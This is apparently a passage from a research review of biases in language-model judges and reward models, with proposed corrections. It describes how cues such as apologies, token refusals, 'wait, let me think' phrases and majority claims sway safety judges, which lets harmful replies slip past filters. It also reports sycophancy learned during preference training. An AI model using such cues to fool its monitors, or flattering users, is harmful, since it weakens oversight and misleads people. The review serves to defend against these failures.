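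The agreement score averages two questions, one about the decision and one about the justification. Raters may therefore have preferred the machines' decisions rather than their explanations. No language-model judge rated these answers, so the study can't show whether such judges share the raters' preference.

Raters also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. They may be prejudiced against machines, or they may have guessed "machine" because they disliked an answer. Randomly assigning author labels would distinguish these explanations. If the prejudice is real, it is roughly the reverse of the label effect in the previous section, where models gave higher scores to work labeled as their own.

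### Judges that go further than people

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) seems to show a large amplification, though in fiction rather than ethics. It compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without that training. Seven students chose between the paired stories, and a panel of judge models scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement.

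| Comparison | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

On the five separate qualities, people gave the reasoning model 58.0% of their votes, while each of the five judge set-ups chose it in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons that weren't tied.

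This could be amplification for GPT-5 and a reversal for DeepSeek, but none of the three human preferences was clearly different from an even split. The readers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). The stories also differed in many ways, so we can't tell which cue was responsible. Sentence length is one candidate, because both the readers and the judge tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, but it can't explain the DeepSeek result, since those two models wrote sentences of similar length.

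The percentages also measure different things. The human figure pools votes from seven people with different tastes, while the judge gives one verdict per pair. A judge with a slight but consistent preference could pick the same side in every pair. The average score gap is a better measure of the preference's strength than the 98.3% figure. Here it was 0.41 points, which isn't trivial on a five-point scale.

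Choices in moral dilemmas show a similar loss of variety. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney in 14 cases. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, while eight models did so in 0.2 to 6.2%. Each model answered all 14 cases 60 times, which is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 60 different people. Still, a developer who relies on one model as a judge will miss the disagreement that a group of people would reveal.

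### How a weak preference becomes a strong one

Reward models can turn a slight human preference into a consistent one even if they learn it accurately. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at cases where only one reply had a given feature. The reply with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time, and the reply with a list 65.5% of the time.

A reward model usually learns scores *s* that predict which reply people will prefer:

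P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

To match a 54.4% preference for jargon, the model needs a score gap of only

ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18

But if two replies are otherwise equal, that small gap puts the one with jargon first every time. Counting wins would then show a 100% preference for jargon, although the model predicts 54.4%. A majority vote of three people who each prefer jargon 54.4% of the time would favor it only about 57% of the time. It would be fairer to compare the model's average predicted probability with the share of individual human votes for jargon.

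The researchers also measured how strongly each of the five features correlated with being preferred. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On average, then, the model came closer to reversing people's mild dislike of the features than to amplifying a human bias.

Cue counts in the training data help explain the biases toward lists and jargon better than the bias toward vagueness. Lists and jargon both correlated positively with preference in the training sample. For vagueness, the human correlation in training was about the same as on the rewritten pairs, where people chose vague replies much less often than the models did. The models may have been rewarding something that accompanies vagueness, such as covering many points.

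### Agreement in preference data

Preferred replies can also contain a cue for a good reason. For example, agreeing with someone is appropriate when they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid and contested ones. The study used a language model to rate how strongly replies agreed with the user in three sets of human preference data. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

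The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and in every dataset the two replies most often agreed equally. But on invalid moral claims, the preference for agreement was strong in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. A judge of ethics trained on Chatbot Arena could learn to reward agreement with bad moral views, even if the average for the whole dataset looked harmless.

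In an earlier study, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness section of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then used those labels to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors even after accounting for truthfulness, although no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The later breakdown suggests that much of this preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it.

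### Biases that are absent in people or reversed

Genre restyling is a clear case of a bias that people lacked. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, story versions misled three of the four judges but hardly changed human labels. Xu and colleagues found that a claim of careful revision raised a small judge's scores, but it also seemed to have little effect on people.

Refusals give a less obvious example of a reversal. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' votes in 49,938 Chatbot Arena pairs with verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. An ethical refusal cites harm or morality, a technical refusal cites a limitation such as lack of live data, and an ethical disclaimer raises a concern but still answers. Users called far more ties than the models did, so the table subtracts losses from wins.

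| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | +3 | +2 | +3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical refusal | −43 | −19 | −31 |
| Technical refusal | −30 | −32 | −42 |

Users and model judges all rated refusals poorly, though the judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did. Giving an ethical reason rather than a technical one had opposite effects on the two groups. Users rated ethical refusals 13 points below technical ones, while GPT-4o rated them 13 points above and Llama 11 points above. Pasch's regressions, which account for length, show the same pattern.

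Refusing is part of a reply's substance, so this doesn't test a surface cue alone. Ethical and technical refusals also respond to different requests, and the study doesn't separate justified refusals from needless ones. A better test would take one request and vary only the reason for declining it. The users had also asked the questions themselves, so they had more reason than a judge to resent a refusal.

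Citations may be another reversal, since fake references swayed people toward an answer in an early study, but the 2026 judges penalize them. Showing people the newer pairs would test whether they still favor answers with fake references.

### Modelling the gap statistically

When a developer has human ratings but no counterfactual pairs, a statistical model can estimate which features separate a judge from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people have an underlying score for each reply, *Z*_human, and that the judge's score is

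*Z*_judge = *βZ*_human + *γX*

Here *X* is a feature such as length, and *β* allows the judge to use a different scale from people. If *γ* is positive, the judge gives the feature more credit than people do, and if it is negative, less.

To estimate these values, the researchers find the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict, either from its output probabilities or by running it 50 times. They convert those probabilities into a position on a continuous scale. Then they fit a model that predicts the human ratings from that position and the features.

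They applied this to six judges on Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, a set of replies that people had scored. *γ* for length was negative for every judge on both. On Chatbot Arena, it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. *γ* for bold text was positive there for all six judges. The sizes aren't directly comparable because each judge has its own scale.

A judge with a negative *γ* may still favor long replies, but less than people do. In Pasch's regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised a reply's wins minus losses by 20 points when users judged and by 10 when GPT-4o did. Llama 3 70B was an exception, at 26 points.

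Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing a preference that people share can make a judge agree with them less. If the aim is to predict which replies users will like, GPT-4o may need to give more credit for length. This doesn't apply to harm ratings, because a long reply isn't safer just because users like it. The estimates are also observational, so length could be a proxy for a feature that the researchers left out.

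For ethical ratings, it also helps to know whether a judge considers different things from people or weighs the same things differently. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* separates these by treating each set of weights as a vector and comparing the direction and size of the judge's vector with those of people's. Suppose people give care a weight of 2 and honesty a weight of 1. A judge with weights of 4 and 2 has the same priorities but reacts twice as strongly, while one with weights of 1 and 2 has different priorities.

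### Other sources of a shared bias

A language-model judge may share a bias with people without having learned it from their ratings. Confident prose in books and on websites often comes from people who know their subject, so a model could learn to associate confidence with quality during pretraining, before it is trained on any ratings.

Testing the model before and after preference training would help show whether a bias comes from human raters, but the closest evidence comes from an assistant rather than a judge. While training Claude 2 against its reward model, Sharma and colleagues found that it increasingly praised work the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. Both kinds of sycophancy were present before this training began, so earlier training must have contributed.

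A bias that first appears during preference training may not come from people. Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements but harmlessness from AI judgements, so a bias in its harm ratings could have come from another model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that retraining on altered data can reduce biases involving jargon and vagueness, but this doesn't show that the original data caused them.

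The rubric is another possible source of bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

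The choice of raters also matters. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed errors that the researchers caught, and trained safety annotators may notice harm that ordinary users overlook. A tester who wants to trace a bias to its source needs raters like those who labelled the training data, working under similar instructions. Deciding whether the judge is wrong requires people who understand the criterion and have time to check the content. Specialists may not share a bias that the judge has in common with hurried crowdworkers, and that bias would still be an error in a harm rating.

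## Choosing a judge: model size and explicit reasoning

A developer who can't retrain a judge can still replace it, usually with a larger model or one that reasons before it answers. Both tend to improve accuracy, but neither reliably removes the effect of surface cues.

### Larger and smaller models

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose larger and smaller judges from each of five model families for their harm comparisons. The table lists the larger model's figure first. The two shifts are absolute changes in win rate, in percentage points.

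| Family | Agreement with people | Shift from answer order | Shift from an apology | Verdicts changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B, 8B) | 71%, 66% | 18, 4 | 6, 12 | 4.2%, 0.3% |
| Claude 3 (Sonnet, Haiku) | 70%, 66% | 16, 29 | 4, 10 | 0.1%, 0.9% |
| Mistral (Large, 8x7B) | 68%, 65% | 12, 1 | 1, 5 | 0.5%, 0.0% |
| GPT-4 (4o, 4o-mini) | 68%, 69% | 15, 23 | 13, 12 | 3.1%, 1.6% |
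| Command R (Plus, R) | 62%, 62% | 13, 0 | 1, 8 | 0.7%, 1.6% |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant write that smaller judges consistently agreed less with people, but their figures show this in only three of the five model families. An apology swayed the larger model less than the smaller one in four families, but a change of order did so in only two.

These two results shouldn't count equally. A developer can cancel a judge's preference for one position by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove the effect of an apology. Verdicts that change on a rerun matter less when comparing two models, because the changes nearly cancel out in the win rate. The larger judge is therefore usually a slightly better choice for comparing models, except in the GPT-4 family.

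The kind of harm being judged can matter more than the model's size. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall agreement with people, but its agreement on sexually explicit content was only 59%, compared with 73% for Mistral Large.

Size seems to help more in the scoring experiment by Xu and colleagues, which attached favourable and unfavourable notes to the same answers. They reported each judge's penalty for unfavourable notes as an effect size, the average drop in score divided by the spread of the scores. The penalty was 0.58 to 0.65 for three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's advantage is even clearer in raw points, because its scores were less spread out than the others'.

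Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty doesn't track model size holds among the three small models, where the smallest had the mildest penalty. But all three reacted more strongly than every other judge, and the penalty was about a quarter smaller in Llama-3.3-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Size may not be the cause, because the large models also differ from the small ones in training and release date.

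The closest thing to a size comparison among current models is between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, both tested in the study of typed decision models by Lukassen and colleagues. Sonnet cost about 23 times as much per verdict. It was more accurate, picking the better of two answers to ordinary user questions 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Haiku. It was also more consistent, repeating 96% of its verdicts when it saw the same pair again, compared with 91% for Haiku. But it was hardly more resistant to cues, which changed 9.3 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance, averaged over the tests, compared with 9.7 for Haiku.

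### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of reasoning from differences in size and training by using three small Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The models chose between two replies at a time from RewardBench, a public test set, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives their accuracy on the safety pairs.

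| Model size | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.8% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| 4 billion | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest of these models from 77% to 96% on maths and coding pairs. On safety, reasoning added only 3.5 points, while a rubric added 11 and needed less computation. The rubric described a correct refusal, told the judge to penalise replies that hedge or amplify harmful content, and also covered needless refusals. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety grading depends on following a policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone. The main results don't include a judge with both a rubric and reasoning.

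The table also shows that a judge model can be too small to be useful. The smallest model did no better than guessing on safety, even with reasoning or a rubric.

The researchers then tested the 4-billion-parameter model with six cues: answer order, padding, a claimed majority, a model's name, a group identity and an irrelevant remark. On average, it kept 91% of its verdicts with reasoning and 85% without. On the safety pairs, which they tested with every cue except padding, the gap was only about 2 points (94% against 92%). Some of the gap may not reflect resistance to cues, because the two modes ran at slightly different temperatures and the rates include random changes. This test did not include apologies, emotional tone or citations.

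The evidence that reasoning helps judges resist surface cues is weaker for larger models. On JudgeBiasBench, cues overturned 10.2% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's correct preferences, 11.8% of DeepSeek-R1's and 12.3% of o4-mini's. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute these low rates to the models' reasoning ability. But the rate for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, was 12.4%, and its 95% interval (11.4 to 13.5%) overlaps almost completely with o4-mini's. Claude-3.7-Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, so its result supports their explanation only if extended reasoning was on.

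Kimi's average was raised by its sensitivity to answer order, which overturned 25.4% of its correct preferences. Without that test, the averages are 10.8% for Kimi, 10.3% for Claude, 12.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.7% for o4-mini. On this evidence, a developer who shows pairs in both orders has little reason to prefer the reasoning models. The judges that did much worse, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo (35.2%) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (26.9%), don't reason either, but they are also older or smaller.

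Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning isn't a reliable fix. The imbalance Xu and colleagues found between unfavourable and favourable cues remained when judges reasoned step by step.

### Text that imitates deliberation

Reasoning models often write something like "wait, let me think" before correcting themselves. A judge that has learned this pattern might treat what follows the phrase as the corrected answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* by putting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers without changing the answers. DeepSeek's models became more likely to choose the second answer.

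The researchers describe this as a weakness of reasoning models, but DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reacted similarly. Even without the phrase, V3 preferred the second answer more strongly than DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, did. On one set of preference pairs, V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for R1. Across four such sets, the average gap was 34.5 points for V3 and 11 for R1. The researchers also suggest a common source in DeepSeek's training data, which explains these results better than reasoning does.

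Their results for false majority claims also contradict their heading that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable. The claims lowered accuracy on preference pairs by an average of 32.5 points for V3 and 20.5 for R1, the reasoning model in that family. Accuracy fell by 36.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B and by 27.8 for a version of it trained to reason. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only about 7 points, so the choice of model family made more difference than reasoning did.

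In a follow-up with 17 judges, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence against reasoning models. They again put short phrases between the answers, always with the wrong answer second. Ordinary models kept about 10% more of their verdicts than reasoning models did. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was nearly 15 points less robust than Qwen2.5-32B, although the two had almost the same accuracy.

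Some of that difference could be noise, because the judges ran at temperature 0.7 and the robustness rate includes random changes. The drop in o1's accuracy on preference pairs, from 79% to 65%, is harder to dismiss as noise. But reasoning doesn't make this weakness inevitable, since GPT-5, which also reasons, was among the most accurate and robust judges in the study.

The follow-up also tested fake reasoning placed after both answers. A bare statement such as "Most experts agree B is correct" misled the judges more than a longer argument or one written to look like reconsideration. That statement claims authority as much as it imitates reasoning, so the result may belong with the evidence on reported approval. Reasoning models resisted the fake reasoning better than ordinary models on factual questions but worse on preference pairs. Many ethical ratings resemble the preference pairs because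 the judge has no answer key, but neither study tested moral or harm ratings.

JudgeBiasBench includes the same "wait" phrase and shows no special weakness in reasoning models. The phrase overturned 8.5% of correct preferences for o4-mini, 11.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.9% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet. Among the judges that don't reason, the rates ranged from 8.7% for Kimi to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The evidence suggests that imitated deliberation sways many judges, but not that reasoning is the cause. Removing such phrases from a judge's input is sensible whichever model is used.

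### Judges from 2024 and 2026

A newer model is often larger and more likely to reason, so many developers in practice are deciding whether to upgrade. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026. Newer judges turned out to be better on some cues and worse on others:

| Cue | Judges from 2024 | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
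| Answer order | Changed 21 and 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance | Changed at most 6 in 100 |
| Claimed majority or famous model name | Swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo | No effect large enough to count as a bias |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it | All five penalised it |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, GPT-4o penalised it | All five penalised it more than GPT-4o did |
| Emotional tone | Strong effect | No weaker |

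The prompt told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The newer judges largely ignored order, but not length. Better instruction-following can't explain all of the improvement, since the prompt didn't mention majority claims.

The average effect of the cues hardly fell, because stronger reactions to padding and citations offset the gains. For GPT-4o, cues changed 8.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain. For the 2026 judges, the figure ranged from 8.6 for Qwen3.8-27B to 11.3 for the much larger GPT-6.1 Sol.

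The newer judges may still be the better choice. On ordinary user questions, they were right 67 to 74% of the time even with cues present, while GPT-4o was right only 65% of the time without any. GPT-4o did better on maths and science questions, where it was right 87% of the time with cues present, compared with 77 to 84% for the newer judges. Both answers in those pairs were correct, but GPT-4-Turbo had written one to be clearer. GPT-4o may have done better only because its standard for clarity is similar to GPT-4-Turbo's.

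All of these pairs tested general quality, and *Style Over Substance* didn't include frontier models, so it is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 react to cues when they rate harm. A reaction that lowers the score of a padded or emotional answer could make a harm rating stricter or have no effect.

### Accuracy and steadiness

Many developers choose the judge that agrees best with human labels, which is a reasonable way to rule out bad judges. On JudgeBiasBench, more accurate judges were generally less swayed by surface cues. Across the eleven text-writing judges, the published figures give a correlation of −0.83 between accuracy on the original pairs and the share of correct preferences that cues overturned.

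Accuracy is much less useful for choosing between good judges. The seven reward models in the benchmark all scored between 79% and 83% on the original pairs, and among them the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, both with 8 billion parameters, had accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1%, but cues overturned 11.4% of the first model's correct preferences and 23.3% of the second's. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the Skywork model's lower rate to larger and better-filtered training data.

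A robustness score can mislead too if it includes random changes. In the study of diffusion judges by Casu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three most accurate of six judges but came last for robustness. It kept 74.2% of its verdicts when cues were present, compared with 87.9% for DiffusionGemma, one of the two smallest models of known size. But Haiku repeated only 80.7% of its verdicts on identical input, while DiffusionGemma repeated 96.9%. Subtracting one from the other gives

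Claude Haiku 4.5: 80.7 − 74.2 = 6.5 verdicts in 100

DiffusionGemma: 96.9 − 87.9 = 9.0 verdicts in 100

By this measure, cues affected DiffusionGemma more, although it had seemed the more robust judge. But the earlier correction for erratic judges, *q* = excess / (2CR − 1), raises the figures to about 11 for Haiku and 10 for DiffusionGemma. The two judges were therefore about equally sensitive to cues, and Haiku's main problem was inconsistency. Inconsistency is easier to fix than sensitivity to cues, because a developer can grade each item several times and take the majority verdict.

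Switching judges may also leave the same mistakes in place. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts as the 2026 language-model judges (a correlation of 0.95 after accounting for differences between judges). Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a cue has had no effect.

### A rule for choosing

The safest approach is to test each candidate judge on the cues and kind of material it will encounter. Accuracy on human-labelled examples can produce a shortlist. Counterfactual pairs can then show how the cues affect each judge's decisions.

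The right choice depends on how common the cue is. Suppose judge A catches 90% of harmful replies when they contain no apology, and an apology changes 20% of those correct verdicts to "safe". Judge B catches 87%, and an apology changes only 2%. If a share *r* of harmful replies contain an apology, and no missed reply becomes a correct verdict, the judges catch

A: 0.90 × (1 − 0.20*r*)

B: 0.87 × (1 − 0.02*r*)

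A catches more harmful replies if *r*, the share of them that contain an apology, is below about 18%, and B catches more if it is higher. People trying to get past a filter can add an apology every time, so the developer should assume that *r* is 100%. A then catches 72% of harmful replies and B catches 85%. The developer also needs to compare the judges on harmless replies, in case the steadier one raises more false alarms.

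The test needs repeating whenever the judge model changes, because a correction tuned to the old judge's reaction to padding or citations could make the new judge worse.

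## Correcting the judge when it grades

Several corrections change how a judge grades without retraining it. They range in cost from rewriting the rubric, which is almost free, to running several judges on every text.

### Rewriting the rubric

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter rubric, which cut the token refusal's flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%, or five replies. The shorter rubric had just two sentences of instructions, which told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look for "specific, convincing, actionable harmful content". The longer rubric had already warned about tone and false refusals. The published counts imply that, with the shorter rubric, the judge caught at least 286 of the 300 harmful replies before any text was added, so the low flip rate doesn't come from missing the vulnerable replies at the start.

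A warning about tone is therefore not enough by itself, but it isn't clear why the shorter rubric worked better. It also puts its instructions before the reply, while the longer one puts the warning after the reply. The comparison used only one small model. The refusal hardly affected grades from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus even with the longer rubric, so a new rubric could not have reduced the effect much.

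The shorter rubric may also cause a few more false alarms. When the researchers added a lecture about weapons and violence to harmless refusals, the judge changed 2.3% of its correct verdicts to "unsafe", compared with 0.4% under the longer rubric. The difference is about five replies and could be due to chance. A developer who rewrites a rubric should still test it on harmless replies and on some cues the rubric doesn't name.

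A rubric can also make a judge stricter without making it less biased. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, fine-tuned small models on either clean answers or answers containing cues such as padding and irrelevant references. GPT-4o then scored the models' replies, once with a minimal prompt and once with a detailed rubric. The rubric lowered every average score. With the minimal prompt, the model trained on clean answers led by about 0.4 points out of 10 on all three test sets. With the rubric, its lead was 0.24, 0.81 and 1.17 points. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the relative penalty for biased answers stayed stable. The replies may also have differed in substance, so the experiment can't show whether the rubric reduced the effect of any cue. Average scores from JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned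 for grading, differed by at most 0.22 points between the two prompts, so rewriting the rubric may do little for such judges.

### How much the prompt and scale matter

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) make the broadest recent comparison of these choices. They had ten reasoning models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and compared the results with human ratings. They converted all the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and found that the judges' averages were usually close to the human average. But changing only the rating scale the judge used could shift its average by up to 0.93 points.

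Most of that problem came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suggest that judges treated zero as neutral rather than as the midpoint between harmless and highly toxic. Among the remaining scales, switching from one to another moved the average by only 0.07 points.

More detailed prompts reduced the average error in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Unlike the minimal prompts, they explained what each score meant and gave examples. A clear definition of the score may matter more than the number of words, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the two-sentence rubric.

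The prompt can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes. In a separate task, the models checked answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the minimal prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, although accuracy hardly changed. In a harm filter, a similar change would mean fewer missed harmful replies and more false alarms, which an accuracy figure alone wouldn't show.

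### Splitting the verdict into questions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges whether a reply contains a specific kind of harm, such as misinformation, instead of asking which reply is safer. They didn't test this. For a harm rating, the questions could be:

1. What instructions, claims or material does the reply provide? Quote the passage.
2. Would that material help someone carry out the harmful request?
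3. Whom could it hurt, and how badly?
4. Does the reply also refuse?

The developer then combines the answers with a fixed rule, under which a refusal can't cancel out harmful material.

Separate questions don't guarantee independent answers. Both rubrics in *Style Over Substance* had separate questions on refusal and harm, yet the token refusal still misled GPT-4o-mini under the longer rubric. The judge had to answer the refusal question first, and that answer may have influenced the next one. Asking each question in a separate request would prevent this, but four questions would then cost about four times as much as one.

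For ethical quality, the questions can come from an established profession. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. A judge scored each of 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six dimensions that a clinical psychologist had defined:

| Dimension | What the judge rates | Weight in the overall score |
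|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection | Noticing signs of a crisis and responding to them | 30% |
| Advice safety | Avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to professionals | 20% |
| Empathy | Recognising and acknowledging feelings | 15% |
| Reliability | Accuracy and suitable referrals | 15% |
| Consistency | Staying coherent across the conversation | 10% |
| Boundary safety | Keeping a suitable relationship between a person and an AI | 10% |

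GPT-5-mini scored higher than the older GPT-4o on crisis detection (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower on advice safety (9.28 versus 9.70). The overall score would have hidden both changes, because it rose only from 9.07 to 9.20, which could be chance. Averaging over a conversation can also hide problems. In a scenario about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection but only 3.6 in the second and third turns, when the teenager was first describing the problem.

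Weighted averages are risky for harm ratings because a high score on one dimension can compensate for a dangerous score on another. With these weights, a reply that scores 1 for advice safety and 10 for everything else gets

0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 8.2

A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum score for each dimension that concerns safety.

Nobody has compared these scores with clinicians' ratings, and the first author's company runs the scoring tool. The study also didn't test whether a cue on one dimension affects scores on the others. A tester could add a sentence of condolence to each reply, which should raise the empathy score but not the advice-safety score. If both rise, the six scores still reflect a general impression.

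### Swapping the order

When a judge compares two replies, the developer can show the pair in both orders and average the verdicts. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts. It prefers A's reply in both orders on 50 prompts and B's in both orders on 20. On the other 30, it picks whichever reply comes first. A wins 80% of comparisons if its replies always come first and 50% if they always come second, so its average is 65%.

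Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Showing each pair once in a random order also balances the effect of order across a large test, without extra judgments, but individual verdicts are still unreliable.

Swapping the order of the replies removes the judge's position bias, but it doesn't show which reply is better on the 30 prompts where the verdict changed. The average counts half of them for each model. That is reasonable if the replies are nearly equal, but if the judge can't detect a serious difference between them, a person needs to look. The share of verdicts that change with the order is therefore worth publishing.

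Swapping doesn't help with cues inside a reply, such as an apology.

### Adjusting for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression to estimate how often a judge would prefer a model's replies if they were the same length as its rival's. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A simplified version of their method is

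P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* + *φL*))

Here *L* is how much longer the model's reply is than the baseline's, *φ* is the credit the judge gives for length, and *θ* is the judge's preference for the model apart from length.

Suppose a model's replies are 100 words longer than the baseline's on 150 prompts, and the judge prefers 105 of them (70%). On another 50 prompts they are 100 words shorter, and the judge prefers 20 (40%). The raw win rate is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. With *L* measured in hundreds of words, the two groups give

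*θ* + *φ* = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

*θ* − *φ* = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

so *θ* = 0.22 and *φ* = 0.63. At equal length *L* is zero, and the predicted win rate is

1 / (1 + e^−0.22) = 55.5%

The full version also accounts for how hard each instruction is, and it gives each extra word less weight as the gap in length grows. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

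*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short replies from each model. If the model in the example had written the longer reply on every prompt, the data would give only the sum *θ* + *φ*, and nobody could tell how much of the preference was due to length.

Developers can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker replies to a few characters and left the good ones intact. The regression attributed the poor results to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of *φ* reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

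*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* applies a similar correction to reward models. It estimates the average reward for replies of about the same length and subtracts it from each score. This raised performance on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

### When the adjustment removes real quality

A regression on length can't separate useful information from padding. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical replies and compared them with its ordinary ones. People preferred the new replies 66.7% of the time. The raw AlpacaEval win rate was 70.2%, but the length-controlled rate was 49.4%, which suggests no improvement. People may favour length too, so their preference isn't a pure measure of quality, but it would be surprising if the extra detail had no value.

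Hu and colleagues propose comparing each reply with a reference reply from the same length band, using five bands between 0 and 1,000 words. The model judge's win rates were then within about 1 point of those from human judges on the three kinds of reply they tested. The method requires reference replies in every band, and the comparison is fair only if those replies are equally good.

Dubois and colleagues note that developers can use the same regression for other cues. Using it to correct harm ratings for apologies would be dangerous, because replies that apologise are often real refusals. *φ* would then include credit for being safe, and removing it would penalise the safer model. A developer could instead use counterfactual pairs to estimate how much credit the judge gives the apology alone, then subtract only that.

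Longer wording hardly affected the harm comparisons in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, so adjusting those comparisons for length could easily distort them more than the length bias does.

### Combining several judges

A jury can cancel out errors that its members don't share. If three judges each make a mistake on 20% of replies, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two are wrong:

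3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

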